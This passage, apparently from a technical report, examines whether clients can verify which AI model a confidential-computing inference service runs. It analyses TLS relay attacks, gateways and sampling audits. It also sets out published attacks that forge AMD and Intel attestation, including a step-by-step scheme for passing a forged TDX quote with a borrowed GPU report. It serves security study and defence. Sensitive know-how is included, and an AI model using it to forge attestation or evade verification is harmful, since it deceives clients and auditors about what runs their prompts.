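| 1. The client's TLS nonce | Meta's Private Processing, in the July list |
| 2. A separate attestation nonce from the client | No named system |
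| 3. The early exporter, a value computed from the client's opening message | No named system |
| 4. The server's public key | No named system |
| 5. Attestation nonce and early exporter | No named system |
| 6. Attestation nonce and public key | Cocos AI, Edgeless Systems' Contrast, a Confidential Computing Consortium prototype, and Meta's updated specification |
| 7. Attestation nonce, public key and early exporter | An earlier IETF draft |

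*Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems* (Sardar, 2026) reports that all the methods failed even at the weakest level, though some are easier to attack than others. If the evidence contains only a nonce, the attacker forwards the nonce as B did above and needs no stolen key. If it contains the server's public key, the attacker also needs A's private key. The attacker opens its own connection to A with the client's nonce, receives the evidence, and uses the stolen key to sign a separate handshake with the client. It can then read the client's traffic because it took part in that handshake's Diffie-Hellman exchange.

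The private key is supposed to stay in the CVM, and the published material doesn't demonstrate a way of stealing it from Cocos AI. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) reproduces the advisory, which covers Cocos AI versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 on AMD and Intel hardware and states only that an attacker "may be able to extract" the key. Sardar and colleagues released their ProVerif models but withheld their exploit code. They suggest several ways a key could leak or become predictable:

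- The CVM's software has a bug that exposes the key.
- The processor supplies poor random numbers. Some AMD Zen 5 chips could return values that weren't random enough while reporting success.
- Someone clones a CVM along with the state of its random number generator.
- Another party supplies the key to the CVM at runtime and keeps a copy.

The last of these matters most when the user doesn't trust the operator. If the operator loads the service's usual TLS key into the CVM from outside, the operator already has the key and can use it to answer from another machine. The TLS key must therefore be generated inside the CVM and never leave it, like the key that signs replies.

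A successful relay lets the attacker read the prompts and answer with any model, which breaks both prompt privacy and model identity. The attacker could also pass each prompt to A and return A's answer, in which case the client gets the right model but still loses its privacy. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) rates the impact on confidentiality and integrity as high. It gives the vulnerability an overall score of 7.5 out of 10, even though it rates the attack as complex and requiring local access. It lists no complete workaround.

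### How vendors and the IETF responded

Cocos AI's developers acknowledged the problem publicly in February 2026. Miladinovic and colleagues argue that the attacker must first break the TEE's memory isolation, but agree that a protocol shouldn't depend entirely on one key staying secret. Cocos AI creates a new key for each connection, so a stolen key should be useful only for that connection, while a server that uses one key for months is much more exposed.

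Sardar and colleagues list further advisories. Edgeless Systems published one on relay attacks in July. In August, Cocos AI disclosed that its AMD verifier could accept evidence with an empty report data field. An empty field contains no key, so accepting one removes the channel binding. Privasys, another vendor, archived its handshake-based version in September and now checks evidence after the handshake.

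Meta's case is less settled. Trail of Bits judged that adding the client's TLS nonce ties each report to one connection. Sardar replies that a TLS nonce doesn't provide freshness, and that the audit missed the relay attack because it used no formal methods. In September, Sardar and colleagues still considered Meta's system and Contrast vulnerable. Trail of Bits also recommends basing the evidence on a value derived from the whole handshake, which is similar to the solution Sardar favours.

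The IETF's working group on Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (SEAT) is discussing such a solution. *Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators* (Sardar, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) proposes completing the TLS handshake first and exchanging evidence afterwards. The evidence includes a value that depends on the connection's secret. In a relay, the client's connection to the attacker and the attacker's connection to A have different secrets, so the value in A's evidence doesn't match the client's connection. An attacker who has A's TLS key would still have to make A's software request a report with a value the attacker chose.

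Checking after the handshake creates a new risk, because the connection is open before the client has seen any evidence. In the minutes of IETF's *SEAT*, Paul Wouters asks how to stop an application from using the connection before attestation has succeeded. For an inference client, this means holding back the first prompt until the check passes. Slides from a March meeting (IETF, 2026) include a request that the working group adopt the post-handshake proposal. A rival draft keeps the evidence in the handshake, but Sardar and colleagues argue that it remains open to relay attacks because its evidence doesn't depend on a shared secret. Another draft had the same weakness, and its authors withdrew it in July.

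None of this shows that remote attestation itself is broken. In the relay attack, the hardware signs true statements about A, but the protocol fails to establish that the client is talking to A. Anjuna's *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* correctly makes this distinction when discussing the news coverage, though Anjuna sells confidential computing software.

### Load balancers, gateways and replicas

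A busy service runs many copies of its model server, called replicas, and a load balancer assigns each connection or request to one of them. Some load balancers forward the encrypted connection without decrypting it. The client's TLS connection then ends inside a replica, and evidence for that connection covers the machine that answers. The next connection may go to a different replica, which the client hasn't checked.

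Other load balancers act as gateways, which decrypt the client's connection, read the request and open a second connection to a replica. If the gateway runs outside a TEE, the operator can read every prompt there and send it anywhere. The client may receive valid evidence from replica 1 but answers from replica 2. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) notes that a valid TLS identity and valid evidence are not enough if they belong to different endpoints.

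A client can deal with this by checking evidence in every session before it sends a prompt. This gives the most direct assurance because the client itself checks the machine at the other end. However, the load balancer must leave the connection encrypted, and the server must produce evidence for each new session. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services* presents TLSLatch, which adds a check for each session to existing services without changing the application, its certificates or its TLS library.

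If a gateway has to read the requests, it can run in its own TEE. The client checks the gateway, and the gateway checks each replica before forwarding anything to it. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes a similar arrangement, in which the phone opens an attested connection to a TEE and an orchestrator service uses attested connections to reach the models. Using a gateway saves the client from checking every replica, but the client now relies on the gateway's code and its list of acceptable weight digests. If the operator can edit that list at runtime, the operator can add the digest of a cheaper model without changing the gateway's measurement. The CPU must therefore measure the list too.

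Signed replies work through any number of ordinary gateways, because a gateway can't change an answer without invalidating the replica's signature. The client has to check the evidence for each replica's signing key once, and again whenever that replica restarts. Because the signature arrives after the client has sent its prompt, it helps verify which model answered but doesn't keep the prompt private. A client that needs both can combine signatures with one of the other methods, or encrypt each prompt to a key from a replica's evidence.

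### Checking a sample of requests

An auditor may want to find out whether a service sends some of its traffic to unattested machines without checking every request. Suppose 5% of requests go to unattested replicas, chosen at random. Each check has a 95% chance of reaching an attested replica, so the chance that 60 independent checks find at least one unattested replica is

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95%

Rarer substitution takes more checks to detect. If only 1% of requests go to unattested replicas, the auditor needs 299 checks for the same confidence, and at 0.1% it needs 2,995. The checks also have to be independent. Many load balancers keep sending a client to the same replica, so 60 requests in one session may amount to a single check.

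The calculation fails completely if the operator can recognise the auditor. The operator can send every check to an attested replica and continue to send 5% of other requests elsewhere. The auditor would then find nothing after 60 checks or after 60,000. Partial recognition also helps the operator. If it recognises 90% of the checks, only 10% of them face the 5% risk, and the chance of detection falls to

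1 − (1 − 0.05 × 0.1)^60 ≈ 26%

An operator may recognize an auditor by its network address, account or test-like prompts, or by its request for evidence if ordinary customers never make one. The operator could also target a single customer, and checks by other people wouldn't reveal that.

Meta's design makes it harder to single out a user. A third-party relay hides the user's network address, the phone presents anonymous credentials, and the load balancer chooses a TEE without knowing who the user is. A service can also send evidence in every session, or a signature with every reply, whether or not anyone will verify it. After these arrive, the client decides at random which ones to verify, when the operator can no longer choose a different replica.

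## Which chip makers and firmware must be trusted, and have they held up?

To believe that a reply came from the weights with digest h, a client has to trust NVIDIA and either Intel or AMD. These companies make the chips, write their security firmware, certify their keys and publish the values that a verifier compares with the evidence. Their record is mixed. On AMD servers, researchers have several times obtained genuine signatures on false reports using only software. The published software attacks on Intel TDX mostly leak data. The most detailed outside study of the H100 found leaks and some unresolved issues, but it doesn't describe a way to forge the GPU's report.

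### Whom the verifier relies on

The table lists the parties and components that a verifier depends on, including the online services that NVIDIA runs for manifests, revocation and verification.

| Party or component | What the client could wrongly believe if it fails | What an outsider can check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NVIDIA's certificate authority | A fake GPU is genuine | The signatures, but not how NVIDIA guards its keys |
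| NVIDIA's manifests | Unsafe firmware is approved | That other clients received the same manifest |
| NVIDIA's revocation service | A withdrawn certificate is still valid | Little beyond the signature on the answer |
| GPU firmware | Any measurement or setting that the firmware chooses to report | The version, but not the source code |
| Intel's or AMD's certificate authority | A fake CPU is genuine | The signatures, as for NVIDIA |
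| CPU microcode and security firmware | The approved CVM image is running | The version, and the source code where the maker publishes it |
| A verification service, such as NRAS | Bad evidence passed the checks | Everything, by running the same checks on the raw evidence |

The CPU matters most for model identity because it signs the measurement of the software that hashes the weights. Anyone who can falsify that measurement can claim any weight hash h. A false GPU certificate allows a less direct attack, in which an operator passes off an emulated GPU as an H100. The CVM would then hash the right weights and send them to the emulator, which could discard them and run a different model.

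Any of these parties can make a mistake, and an intruder or employee could steal its signing keys. A government could also order a company to certify a false key or sign special firmware. NVIDIA, Intel and AMD are all based in California, so choosing a different CPU maker doesn't protect a client from a US order. A public log of certificates, firmware and manifests would make it harder to give one client a special version, much as Tinfoil's log does for CVM images.

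A client that runs its own verifier can keep copies of the manifests, but it still needs current revocation data from the chip makers. If its verifier accepts certificates when the revocation service doesn't respond, anyone who can block the connection can hide a revocation.

Clients must trust the chip maker even when independent checks are available, because they have no other way to learn which keys belong to real chips. Published source code helps only partly. AMD has released source code for its SEV firmware, but researchers in 2025 consulted public version 1.55:25, while their test machine ran 1.55:44.

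### What outsiders found on the H100

Gu and colleagues scanned the H100's registers and logged the driver's exchanges with the GPU. They also intercepted calls to NVIDIA's closed libraries and read the shared memory that the host can see, which let them study six kinds of traffic between the CVM and the GPU. They reported their findings to NVIDIA's security team.

| What they examined | What the host can see or change | What this implies for integrity |
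| --- | --- | --- |
| Control registers | 1,042 fields still return non-zero values | Unknown, because NVIDIA doesn't document them |
| Commands to the GSP | Queue headers in plaintext | The host might reorder, repeat or drop commands |
| Memory transfers through the GSP | Transfer time, which depends on size | No problem found |
| Reports of memory faults | When the GPU logs a fault | No problem found |
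| Setup of memory-management channels through SEC2 | Queue pointers and completion signals | The host might redirect SEC2, but SEC2 checks signatures on commands |
| Erasing of GPU memory | Erase commands and completion signals | The host might interfere with the signal that erasing has finished |
| CUDA traffic, including weights | Unknown | Unknown |

The register scan only read values, so it doesn't show whether the host can change any of the 1,042 fields. Changing a field that controls something important could matter much more than reading it.

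Gu and colleagues decoded 1,588 types of command that the driver can send to the GSP. The driver encrypts each command's contents, and the GSP rejects altered contents. But the header and the pointers that mark the next command are in plaintext, and the host can change them. This is the finding most relevant to integrity, and Gu and colleagues conclude that it "may partially undermine execution integrity". They don't demonstrate an attack that makes the GPU run a different model. To do that, an operator would have to reorder commands in a way that has a specific useful effect and doesn't just crash the driver.

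Gu and colleagues recorded 4,394 memory transfers over the life of a CVM and found that transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 8 to 256 bytes. A host could therefore use the timing to estimate the size of a transfer, but not to change the data. The researchers recommend that NVIDIA encrypt the headers and either make transfers take a constant time or add random delays.

CUDA is the largest gap, because the weights, the GPU programs and the instructions for starting those programs all pass through its closed libraries. Gu and colleagues could see which keys CUDA requests but not how it uses them. The GPU's firmware is also closed, so outsiders know least about the parts that handle the weights and produce the GPU's evidence.

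### Leaks, altered execution and forged evidence

Security flaws in a TEE can leak data, alter what the software does, or make false evidence look genuine. Leaked prompts harm the client's privacy and leaked weights harm the model's owner, but neither leak makes a claim about h false, because the server still loaded and ran the same weights.

Skyfall, an attack on SEV-SNP from researchers at ETH Zurich and Google, is a leak of this kind. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the host deliberately makes a CVM fail to start, which leaves part of the CVM's saved state in the processor's cache, where the host can read it. The researchers recovered a disk-encryption key from a test CVM whose kernel they had changed to pause while the key was in the processor's registers. AMD lists a microcode fix dated 12 August 2026 and planned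 to give server makers the matching platform firmware in November. The researchers' page, *SKYFALL*, identifies the flaw as CVE-2026-40671.

An operator with the disk key could decrypt private weights. It still couldn't change them unnoticed on a server that also uses dm-verity.

Leaks of other keys are more serious. An attacker who steals the private key that a server uses to sign replies can sign text from any model and attach h to it until clients stop accepting the key. A stolen attestation key is worse, because its holder can forge an entire report, with any launch measurement and any report data, without running the approved software or even having a copy of the weights.

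AMD doesn't always treat a new leak as a new vulnerability. PowerHooK uses software readings of the processor's power consumption to extract parts of encryption keys. AMD responded that the researchers had found another way to exploit known vulnerabilities, and that the method needs access to the interface that reports power use. AMD took a similar view of *SNPeek*, a toolkit for measuring leaks from SEV-SNP. A fully patched machine may therefore still have side channels.

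StackWarp lets a malicious host alter execution inside a CVM by moving its stack pointer, which marks where a running program keeps its working data and return addresses (The Hacker News, *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs*, 2026). Researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center in Germany used this to bypass password checks and run code in the CVM's kernel. On an inference server, an attacker with that much control could replace the model after startup.

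The CISPA researchers also recovered a 2,048-bit RSA private key from a single faulty signature, so a flaw in execution can lead to a stolen key. StackWarp requires the attacker to run code on the same processor core as the CVM through hyperthreading, which lets one core run two programs at once. AMD released microcode fixes in July and October 2025. AMD's attestation report shows whether hyperthreading is on, so a verifier can reject machines that use it.

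AMD gave StackWarp a severity score of 4.6 out of 10. Scores like this are low partly because the attacker must already be an administrator of the host. That is a major obstacle in most computer systems, but a client trying to check on the operator has to assume the operator already has that access.

### Fabricked

*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) describes how an operator who controls the host's software can make an AMD processor sign a false measurement. The attack needs no stolen key, no physical access and no code inside the victim's CVM. The researchers, at ETH Zurich, told AMD about the flaw in August 2025 and disclosed it publicly in April 2026.

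SEV-SNP relies on an access table in main memory, which AMD calls the Reverse Map Table. For each 4 KB page of memory, the table records the page's owner and what may write to it. The processor checks this table before it allows a write. AMD's security processor, a small separate core that also signs attestation reports, fills in the table when the host turns on SEV-SNP. The table includes entries that protect the table itself.

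The security processor's writes reach main memory through Infinity Fabric, the network that connects the parts of an AMD chip. Infinity Fabric has one set of routing rules for main memory and another for devices such as network cards. The security processor sets the memory rules and locks them. The motherboard's firmware sets the device rules, because it detects which devices are attached. An operator can replace this firmware on some servers, and large cloud companies often design their own motherboards. AMD therefore treats the motherboard firmware as untrusted.

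Two weaknesses made the attack possible:

- The security processor didn't check that the motherboard firmware had locked the device rules. Malicious firmware could leave them open to change.
- Infinity Fabric applied the device rules to the security processor's writes first, even when those writes were meant for main memory. It didn't do this for ordinary CPU cores.

A malicious host can use the device rules to send the security processor's writes to the wrong place while the processor is filling in the access table. The table never receives its protective entries, but the processor still reports that SEV-SNP started successfully. The host can then edit the table to give itself write access to protected pages.

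Schlüter and colleagues used this to forge attestation reports. The security processor stores each CVM's launch measurement in a protected page and copies it into reports on request. The researchers recorded the measurement of an approved image, started an altered image, and replaced the altered image's measurement with the recorded one. In every attempt, the security processor then signed a report that described the approved image.

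They also turned on debug mode in a CVM that had started with it off. In debug mode, the host can use the security processor to decrypt or change any part of the CVM's memory. Each attempt had a 50% chance of success. Over 1,006 experiments, the attack took an average of 1.97 attempts and 1.59 milliseconds. The client can't prevent this by checking the debug setting at the start of a session, because the host can change the setting afterwards.

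With the forged report, the client in the running example can't rely on h, however it enters the evidence. Suppose the approved image has the root hash R on its kernel command line. The operator starts another image that loads a cheaper model, and the signed report still contains the approved launch measurement, which covers R. If the server is supposed to put h in the report data field, the altered image can write h there. The client's nonce is fresh, the signature is genuine, the certificates lead to AMD, and the GPU's report could be genuine too. A reproducible build doesn't help either, because rebuilding the approved image from source gives the same measurement as the report.

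The researchers tested Fabricked on one chip, AMD's Zen 5 EPYC 9135. They had no suitable motherboard for Zen 3 or Zen 4, and they didn't try the attack on a cloud provider's machine because altered firmware could have damaged it. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) assigns the flaw CVE-2025-54510 and a severity score of 5.9. Its summary mentions only "some Zen 5-based products", but it also lists fixes for Zen 3 and Zen 4. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* interprets this as a sign that more chips may be affected.

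| Server chips | Generation | Minimum SNP firmware version that a verifier should require | Date of AMD's fix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EPYC 7003 | Zen 3 | 29, plus a mitigation bit in the report | 2 December 2025 |
| EPYC 8004 and 9004 | Zen 4 | 28 | 15 December 2025 |
| EPYC 9005 | Zen 5 | 5 | 26 November 2025 |

AMD released fixes for most of its embedded chips in January and February 2026 and planned the last one for April.

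Schlüter and colleagues proposed that the security processor check or set the lock itself before starting SEV-SNP, then rebuild its map of memory. They also recommended that the processor's writes to main memory follow the memory rules. They couldn't tell from outside whether this second change would need new hardware.

### Other attacks on AMD and Intel

Fixing Fabricked didn't make SEV-SNP's startup safe. The same research group had corrupted the access table before, in RMPocalypse, and later did so again in Mior. XCA's *Mior* (2026), the researchers' own page, describes how the attack redirects the security processor's reads and writes to a device the attacker controls. The researchers believe the security processor reads the values back to check them, and the device returns the expected values. The debug-mode attack worked in all 1,000 attempts, and in a separate test the researchers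 forged a report.

According to The Hacker News, the Mior team also used an EPYC 9135 and considers Zen 3 and Zen 4 potentially affected. Mior is unrelated to the flaws behind Fabricked, so a machine with the Fabricked fix can still be vulnerable to Mior. AMD lists SEV firmware for Mior dated 12 August 2026 and planned to send server makers the platform firmware in December.

Two more attacks from the group go through the security processor. In Staleus, the security processor and the ordinary cores can read different versions of the same memory, and XCA explains that this lets a host alter the page that holds a CVM's attestation data. In BreakFAST, the host causes the security processor to turn off a protection on the CVM's memory. XCA reports that this attack also produced forged attestation. In each case, the security processor relied on some part of the chip that the host could influence.

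AMD's processors also had a flaw in how they checked microcode, the low-level code that controls how a processor carries out instructions. A processor should load only microcode updates signed by its maker, but in February 2025 Google researchers disclosed that AMD's signature check used an insecure hash function (CVE-2024-56161, also known as EntrySign). This let a host administrator create microcode that the processor accepted as AMD's. The researchers demonstrated the flaw with an update that made the random number instruction always return 4. Predictable random numbers can expose the keys that a CVM generates, and malicious microcode could also alter the CVM's execution in other ways. AMD released corrected microcode and firmware that lets a verifier confirm the fix from the attestation report.

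Gu and colleagues cite TDXdown, TDXploit and TELESCOPE as recent software attacks on Intel TDX. In TDXdown (Wilke, Sieck and Eisenbarth, 2024), the host single-steps the CVM, interrupting it after every instruction and observing what it does in between. This can reveal a secret key if the program's path depends on the key. Intel's security software, the TDX module, is supposed to detect frequent interruptions and prevent single-stepping, but TDXdown bypasses this protection. Intel fixed the bypass in version 1.5.06 of the module (CVE-2024-27457). The fix didn't end single-stepping attacks, as TDXploit reported new techniques in 2025.

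These TDX attacks leak data and don't directly forge a quote, but that alone doesn't show that TDX is the safer choice. AMD's openness has probably helped researchers find more of its flaws. Schlüter and colleagues first considered testing Intel's protection against malicious motherboard firmware too, but gave up because Intel's checks are proprietary and undocumented. They turned to AMD partly because it had published source code and documentation. Google's Project Zero found no weakness in this part of TDX in an earlier review, but also complained about the missing specifications and source code.

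None of the attacks in this section requires physical access to the machine. An operator that owns the hardware can also use physical attacks such as DDRop, which places an interposer on the memory connection.

### How a patch reaches the verifier

A firmware patch protects a client only if the operator installs it and the verifier requires it. If the verifier's policy still allows the old firmware, an operator who wants to cheat can keep running it, and the verifier will accept the machine's reports because their signatures are still valid.

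For AMD, the policy is a list of minimum version numbers. Each report includes the versions of the microcode and security firmware, and the signing key depends on them. In simplified form, if s_v is the secret for firmware version v, then

s_(v−1) = H(s_v)

Firmware at version 5 can apply the hash function to compute the secrets for earlier versions, but it can't compute the secret for version 6. AMD certifies a separate public key for each combination of versions. An EPYC 9005 with firmware older than version 5 therefore can't sign a report as version 5, even if its operator uses Fabricked to falsify the launch measurement. Once the verifier requires version 5, that operator's reports fail verification.

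This protection depends on the chip's root secret, from which the chip derives the secrets for all versions. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts this root secret from AMD's Zen 3 server chips. The researchers ran it on an EPYC 7413 and installed firmware through the server's management controller. The attack requires running code on the security processor, but any firmware version will do, including an outdated one. The researchers used a firmware flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021. Whoever has the root secret can compute the key for the newest version and sign a report that appears to come from a fully patched machine, so raising the minimum version doesn't help. A verifier has to reject that particular chip, if it knows which one, or stop accepting all affected chips.

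Intel publishes the security status of each version, which a verifier can use to mark a machine as out of date, as in Intel's sample token. NVIDIA can update its manifests or revoke certificates. Revocation is the right response to a stolen key. When an update can fix a bug, requiring a minimum version is better because patched machines can keep working.

The delay before any of this happens can be long. AMD learned of Fabricked on 3 August 2025 and released the fix for EPYC 9005 chips 115 days later, on 26 November. It published the advisory with the minimum version 139 days after that, on 14 April 2026. During those eight months, an attacker who knew of the flaw could have produced false reports that passed every published check. The secrecy gives server owners time to install the patch before attackers learn of the flaw, but in confidential computing the server owner may be the attacker.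 Schlüter and colleagues acknowledge that cloud providers have to hear about such flaws before their clients.

If the verifier raises the minimum version as soon as the advisory appears, it may reject honest operators still waiting for firmware from their server makers. For Mior, those makers weren't due to get the platform firmware until about a month after the attack became public. If the verifier waits, it accepts evidence that it knows could be forged. A signed result from a verification service can also remain valid after the policy changes, so short expiry times help.

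A new minimum version also affects evidence that a client has already stored. Suppose a client kept a signed reply from January 2026 and a report from an EPYC 9005 with older firmware. The signatures are still valid, but since April the client has known that the operator could have forged the launch measurement. The report doesn't show whether the operator did. The client might reasonably keep the record as weak evidence of which model it used, but anyone who needs more certainty would have to repeat the work on a patched machine.

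## Can an operator who owns the hardware forge the evidence?

An operator with physical access to an Intel server can extract the key that the processor's evidence depends on, using equipment that costs less than $1,000. The operator can then use that key on any computer to sign quotes that list whatever software and weight digest it chooses. Academic researchers demonstrated this on recent server chips in October 2025. Intel can't fix this with a firmware update, and both Intel and AMD exclude such attacks from what their products protect against.

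### Reversed roles

Chip makers designed confidential computing for customers who rent a machine and don't trust its owner, such as a hospital that runs its own software on patient records in a cloud. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, explains that a TEE separates the party that runs the chip from the one that secures it and the one that controls the data. In the hospital's case, the cloud company runs the chip, Intel or AMD secures it, and the hospital controls the data.

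When an outsider checks an AI company, the company is the tenant, like the hospital, because it writes the inference server, chooses the weights and launches the CVM. The chip makers set out to protect the tenant, but the outsider has to guard against it. The company has a motive to swap the model, and if it also owns the machines, it can physically open them.

NVIDIA describes three ways to deploy its confidential computing products, and they differ in how well they serve an outside client.

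| Deployment mode | Whom it guards against | Whom the client still has to trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The tenant controls a dedicated host and all its software | The owner of the infrastructure | The tenant's host software and administrators |
| The tenant controls a CVM | Privileged software on the host | Whoever can log in to the CVM |
| The tenant controls containers in confidential pods | Privileged software on the host | Whoever sets the policy for the pods |

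NVIDIA markets the first mode to AI labs as Confidential Bare-Metal and says that the labs "operate and verify the environment themselves". This mode protects a lab from the company that rents it the hardware, but it doesn't stop the lab's own administrators from loading a different model. The other two modes can restrict the operator's staff if the measured image allows no logins. A client of a service that uses NVIDIA confidential computing should therefore ask which mode it uses.

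Even the stricter modes assume that nobody attacks the machine physically. This assumption matters because of how server processors encrypt their memory.

### The same data gives the same ciphertext

Server processors from Intel and AMD encrypt memory deterministically. The encrypted value, or ciphertext, depends only on a key K, the memory address a and the value v:

c = E(K, a, v)

Suppose a program writes 0, then 1, then 0 again at one address. The table compares invented ciphertexts for these writes under this scheme and under one that also mixes in a counter, which goes up with every write.

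| Write | Value | Deterministic encryption | Encryption with a counter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0 | 9c41 | 9c41 |
| Second | 1 | 27e8 | 27e8 |
| Third | 0 | 9c41 | b05d |

Someone watching the memory connection can't decrypt 9c41, but with deterministic encryption, they can see that the first and third values are equal. If they also know the program started by writing 0, they know the third value is 0. By watching a program handle known values, they can build a dictionary that translates ciphertexts at that address into data.

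An attacker who can also change what the processor reads could replay old data by putting 9c41 back after the second write. Unless the processor could recognise old data, it would decrypt 9c41 to 0 and continue as if the second write had never happened.

Intel's earlier SGX design for PCs had stronger protection. *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, says Intel moved to deterministic encryption to raise the amount of encrypted memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. The 140 GB of weights in the running example would not have fitted in the old design's encrypted memory.

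### WireTap and Battering RAM

An attacker can see the ciphertexts by putting an interposer between the processor and a memory module. In a similar attack in 2020, described in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, Lee, Jung and colleagues used the memory connection to observe which addresses an enclave accessed. Chuang and colleagues write that earlier work put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, which made the threat easy to dismiss.

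Two groups published much cheaper attacks on DDR4 memory in autumn 2025. WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, reads memory traffic without altering it. It targets SGX on Intel's 3rd-generation Xeon servers and uses equipment that costs less than $1,000. The researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that they had extracted attestation keys, which would let an attacker "masquerade as genuine SGX hardware" while running code without protection.

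*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a survey by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, reports that the extraction took less than 45 minutes and that Intel's verification library accepted the forged quotes. The researchers used a forged quote to join the test network of Secret, a blockchain that keeps its data private, and received the network's secret seed.

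Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, uses an interposer to change memory traffic and works against both Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP. KU Leuven reports that the interposer costs less than €50. It behaves normally while the server starts, then later redirects protected addresses to memory that the attacker controls. This bypasses the start-up checks that Intel and AMD added after BadRAM, an earlier attack by the same team. Intel confirms that the method lets an attacker read and write SGX-protected memory, and that both attacks can reach SGX attestation keys.

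On AMD, redirecting memory also lets an attacker corrupt or replay a CVM's encrypted data. This could be as serious as a stolen key, because Fabricked had already produced a false report by replacing the stored launch measurement.

### TEE.fail

TEE.fail extended the listening attack to DDR5 memory, which newer servers use, and to Intel TDX. Chuang and colleagues built their equipment from second-hand parts for less than $1,000 and tested it on 5th-generation Intel Xeon and AMD Zen 5 processors. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 as affected. The attacker must also control the host's operating system, which an operator normally does.

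Each Intel server has a Provisioning Certification Key (PCK) that Intel certifies. An Intel enclave uses the PCK to certify a second key, which signs the quotes. The researchers extracted the PCK while the enclave was signing.

These signatures use a secret number k, which the program chooses afresh each time. If r and s are the two parts of the signature, z is a number computed from the message's hash and q is a public constant, anyone who learns k can calculate the private key d:

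d = (s × k − z) / r mod q

The program splits k into small groups of bits and uses each group to look up a value in a table. With four-bit groups, for example, the table has 16 entries. The program fills the table with known values, so the attacker can record the ciphertext of each entry. When the program later looks up a value, the ciphertext shows which entry it used, and therefore four bits of k. A 256-bit k would take 64 lookups, and the researchers needed only one signing operation.

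Careful programmers write this code so that its running time and the memory addresses it accesses don't depend on the secret. This defends against many side-channel attacks, but the data still passes through memory, where deterministic encryption reveals when a value repeats.

Chuang and colleagues used the PCK to certify their own attestation key, then signed SGX and TDX quotes with that key outside any TEE. The PCK came from a machine with Intel's highest status, "UpToDate", so a verifier that rejects outdated firmware would still have accepted the quotes. The Ritual engineer's survey reports that the attack takes about 15 minutes and that one accepted quote contained nonsensical measurements.

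The operator needs to take the key from only one server, which can be in an office. The operator can then use that key to forge quotes for a whole data centre, so an inspector could examine every machine there and find no interposer.

On Zen 5, the researchers extracted private keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, while it was signing inside a CVM, but they didn't say they had forged an AMD attestation report. AMD's ciphertext hiding feature stops host software from reading a CVM's encrypted memory, but an interposer reads the ciphertext from the wires.

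An operator who extracts a server's reply-signing key this way can attach h to any model's output without forging a report. Chuang and colleagues similarly took a Secret node's private key directly from its enclave on Intel, without using the PCK. Fixing only Intel's attestation enclave would therefore leave keys in other software exposed.

### Borrowing a GPU report

TEE.fail also affects GPU services, although it doesn't break NVIDIA's hardware. As described in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the verifier checks a TDX quote together with an NVIDIA report. An operator can forge the quote and borrow the report:

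1. The operator extracts the PCK from one Intel server.
2. The client connects to an ordinary server that runs a smaller model, and sends a nonce.
3. The ordinary server writes a quote with the approved measurements. In the report data field, it puts a hash of its own public key, the nonce and h. It signs the quote with a key certified by the stolen PCK.
4. It forwards the GPU nonce to another computer that has a genuine H100 in confidential mode, and gets back a genuine report.
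5. The client finds that both pieces of evidence are valid and sends its prompts to the ordinary server.

The GPU's report is genuine but doesn't identify a CVM, so the client relies on the forged quote to learn which machine the GPU is in. Chuang and colleagues showed that this attack works against dstack, Phala's software for running containers on TDX. They used a GPU report from a different computer to pass NVIDIA attestation for a notebook service and a language model front end, neither of which had any TEE protection.

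Channel binding doesn't prevent this forgery, because the forger writes the evidence and can include the right connection value. Encryption between the CVM and the GPU doesn't either, because the operator's ordinary server doesn't use it.

Tying the GPU's report to the CPU would stop an operator from using a report from a stranger's GPU. The GPU could sign the identity of the CPU it is attached to, and the verifier could compare it with the identity in the quote. The client would then have to trust NVIDIA's firmware to identify the CPU correctly. An operator with a stolen PCK could still attach a genuine H100 to the server that the key came from, get a matching report, and run the smaller model somewhere else, so the CPU's key would also need protection.

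### Why Intel and AMD won't patch this

Intel says that when an attacker has physical access, its memory encryption gives limited confidentiality and no protection against altered or replayed data. It notes that it published these limits in 2021, and it doesn't plan to issue a CVE for WireTap or Battering RAM. Intel took the same position on TEE.fail. In its response, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD likewise calls physical attacks out of scope and announces no plans for mitigations.

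This fits the original purpose of confidential computing. A hospital that rents from a large cloud can reasonably rely on the cloud's guards and locked doors. Relying on the operator's physical security makes less sense for a service whose users chose TEEs because they didn't want to trust the operator. Researchers who build attestation systems usually make the same assumption as the chip makers. *PAL*M*, for example, excludes interposers and physical GPU swaps.

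A verifier could respond to Fabricked by requiring newer firmware, but no newer version fixes this attack. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, a microcode update can't change the memory encryption of current CPUs. Vulnerable machines can keep their "UpToDate" status, and a verifier can't tell from a quote whether somebody has extracted the key.

Intel says that an integrity mode on 5th-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors gives additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM, which redirect memory accesses. That mode checks for altered data, so it wouldn't stop TEE.fail, whose interposer only reads memory.

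NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 puts NVIDIA CPUs and GPUs in one security domain. That might make it harder to combine evidence from different machines, but NVIDIA's description doesn't mention interposers, so a client shouldn't assume it resists them. Chuang and colleagues call for more research into memory encryption that is scalable and non-deterministic.

### Evidence of where the machine is

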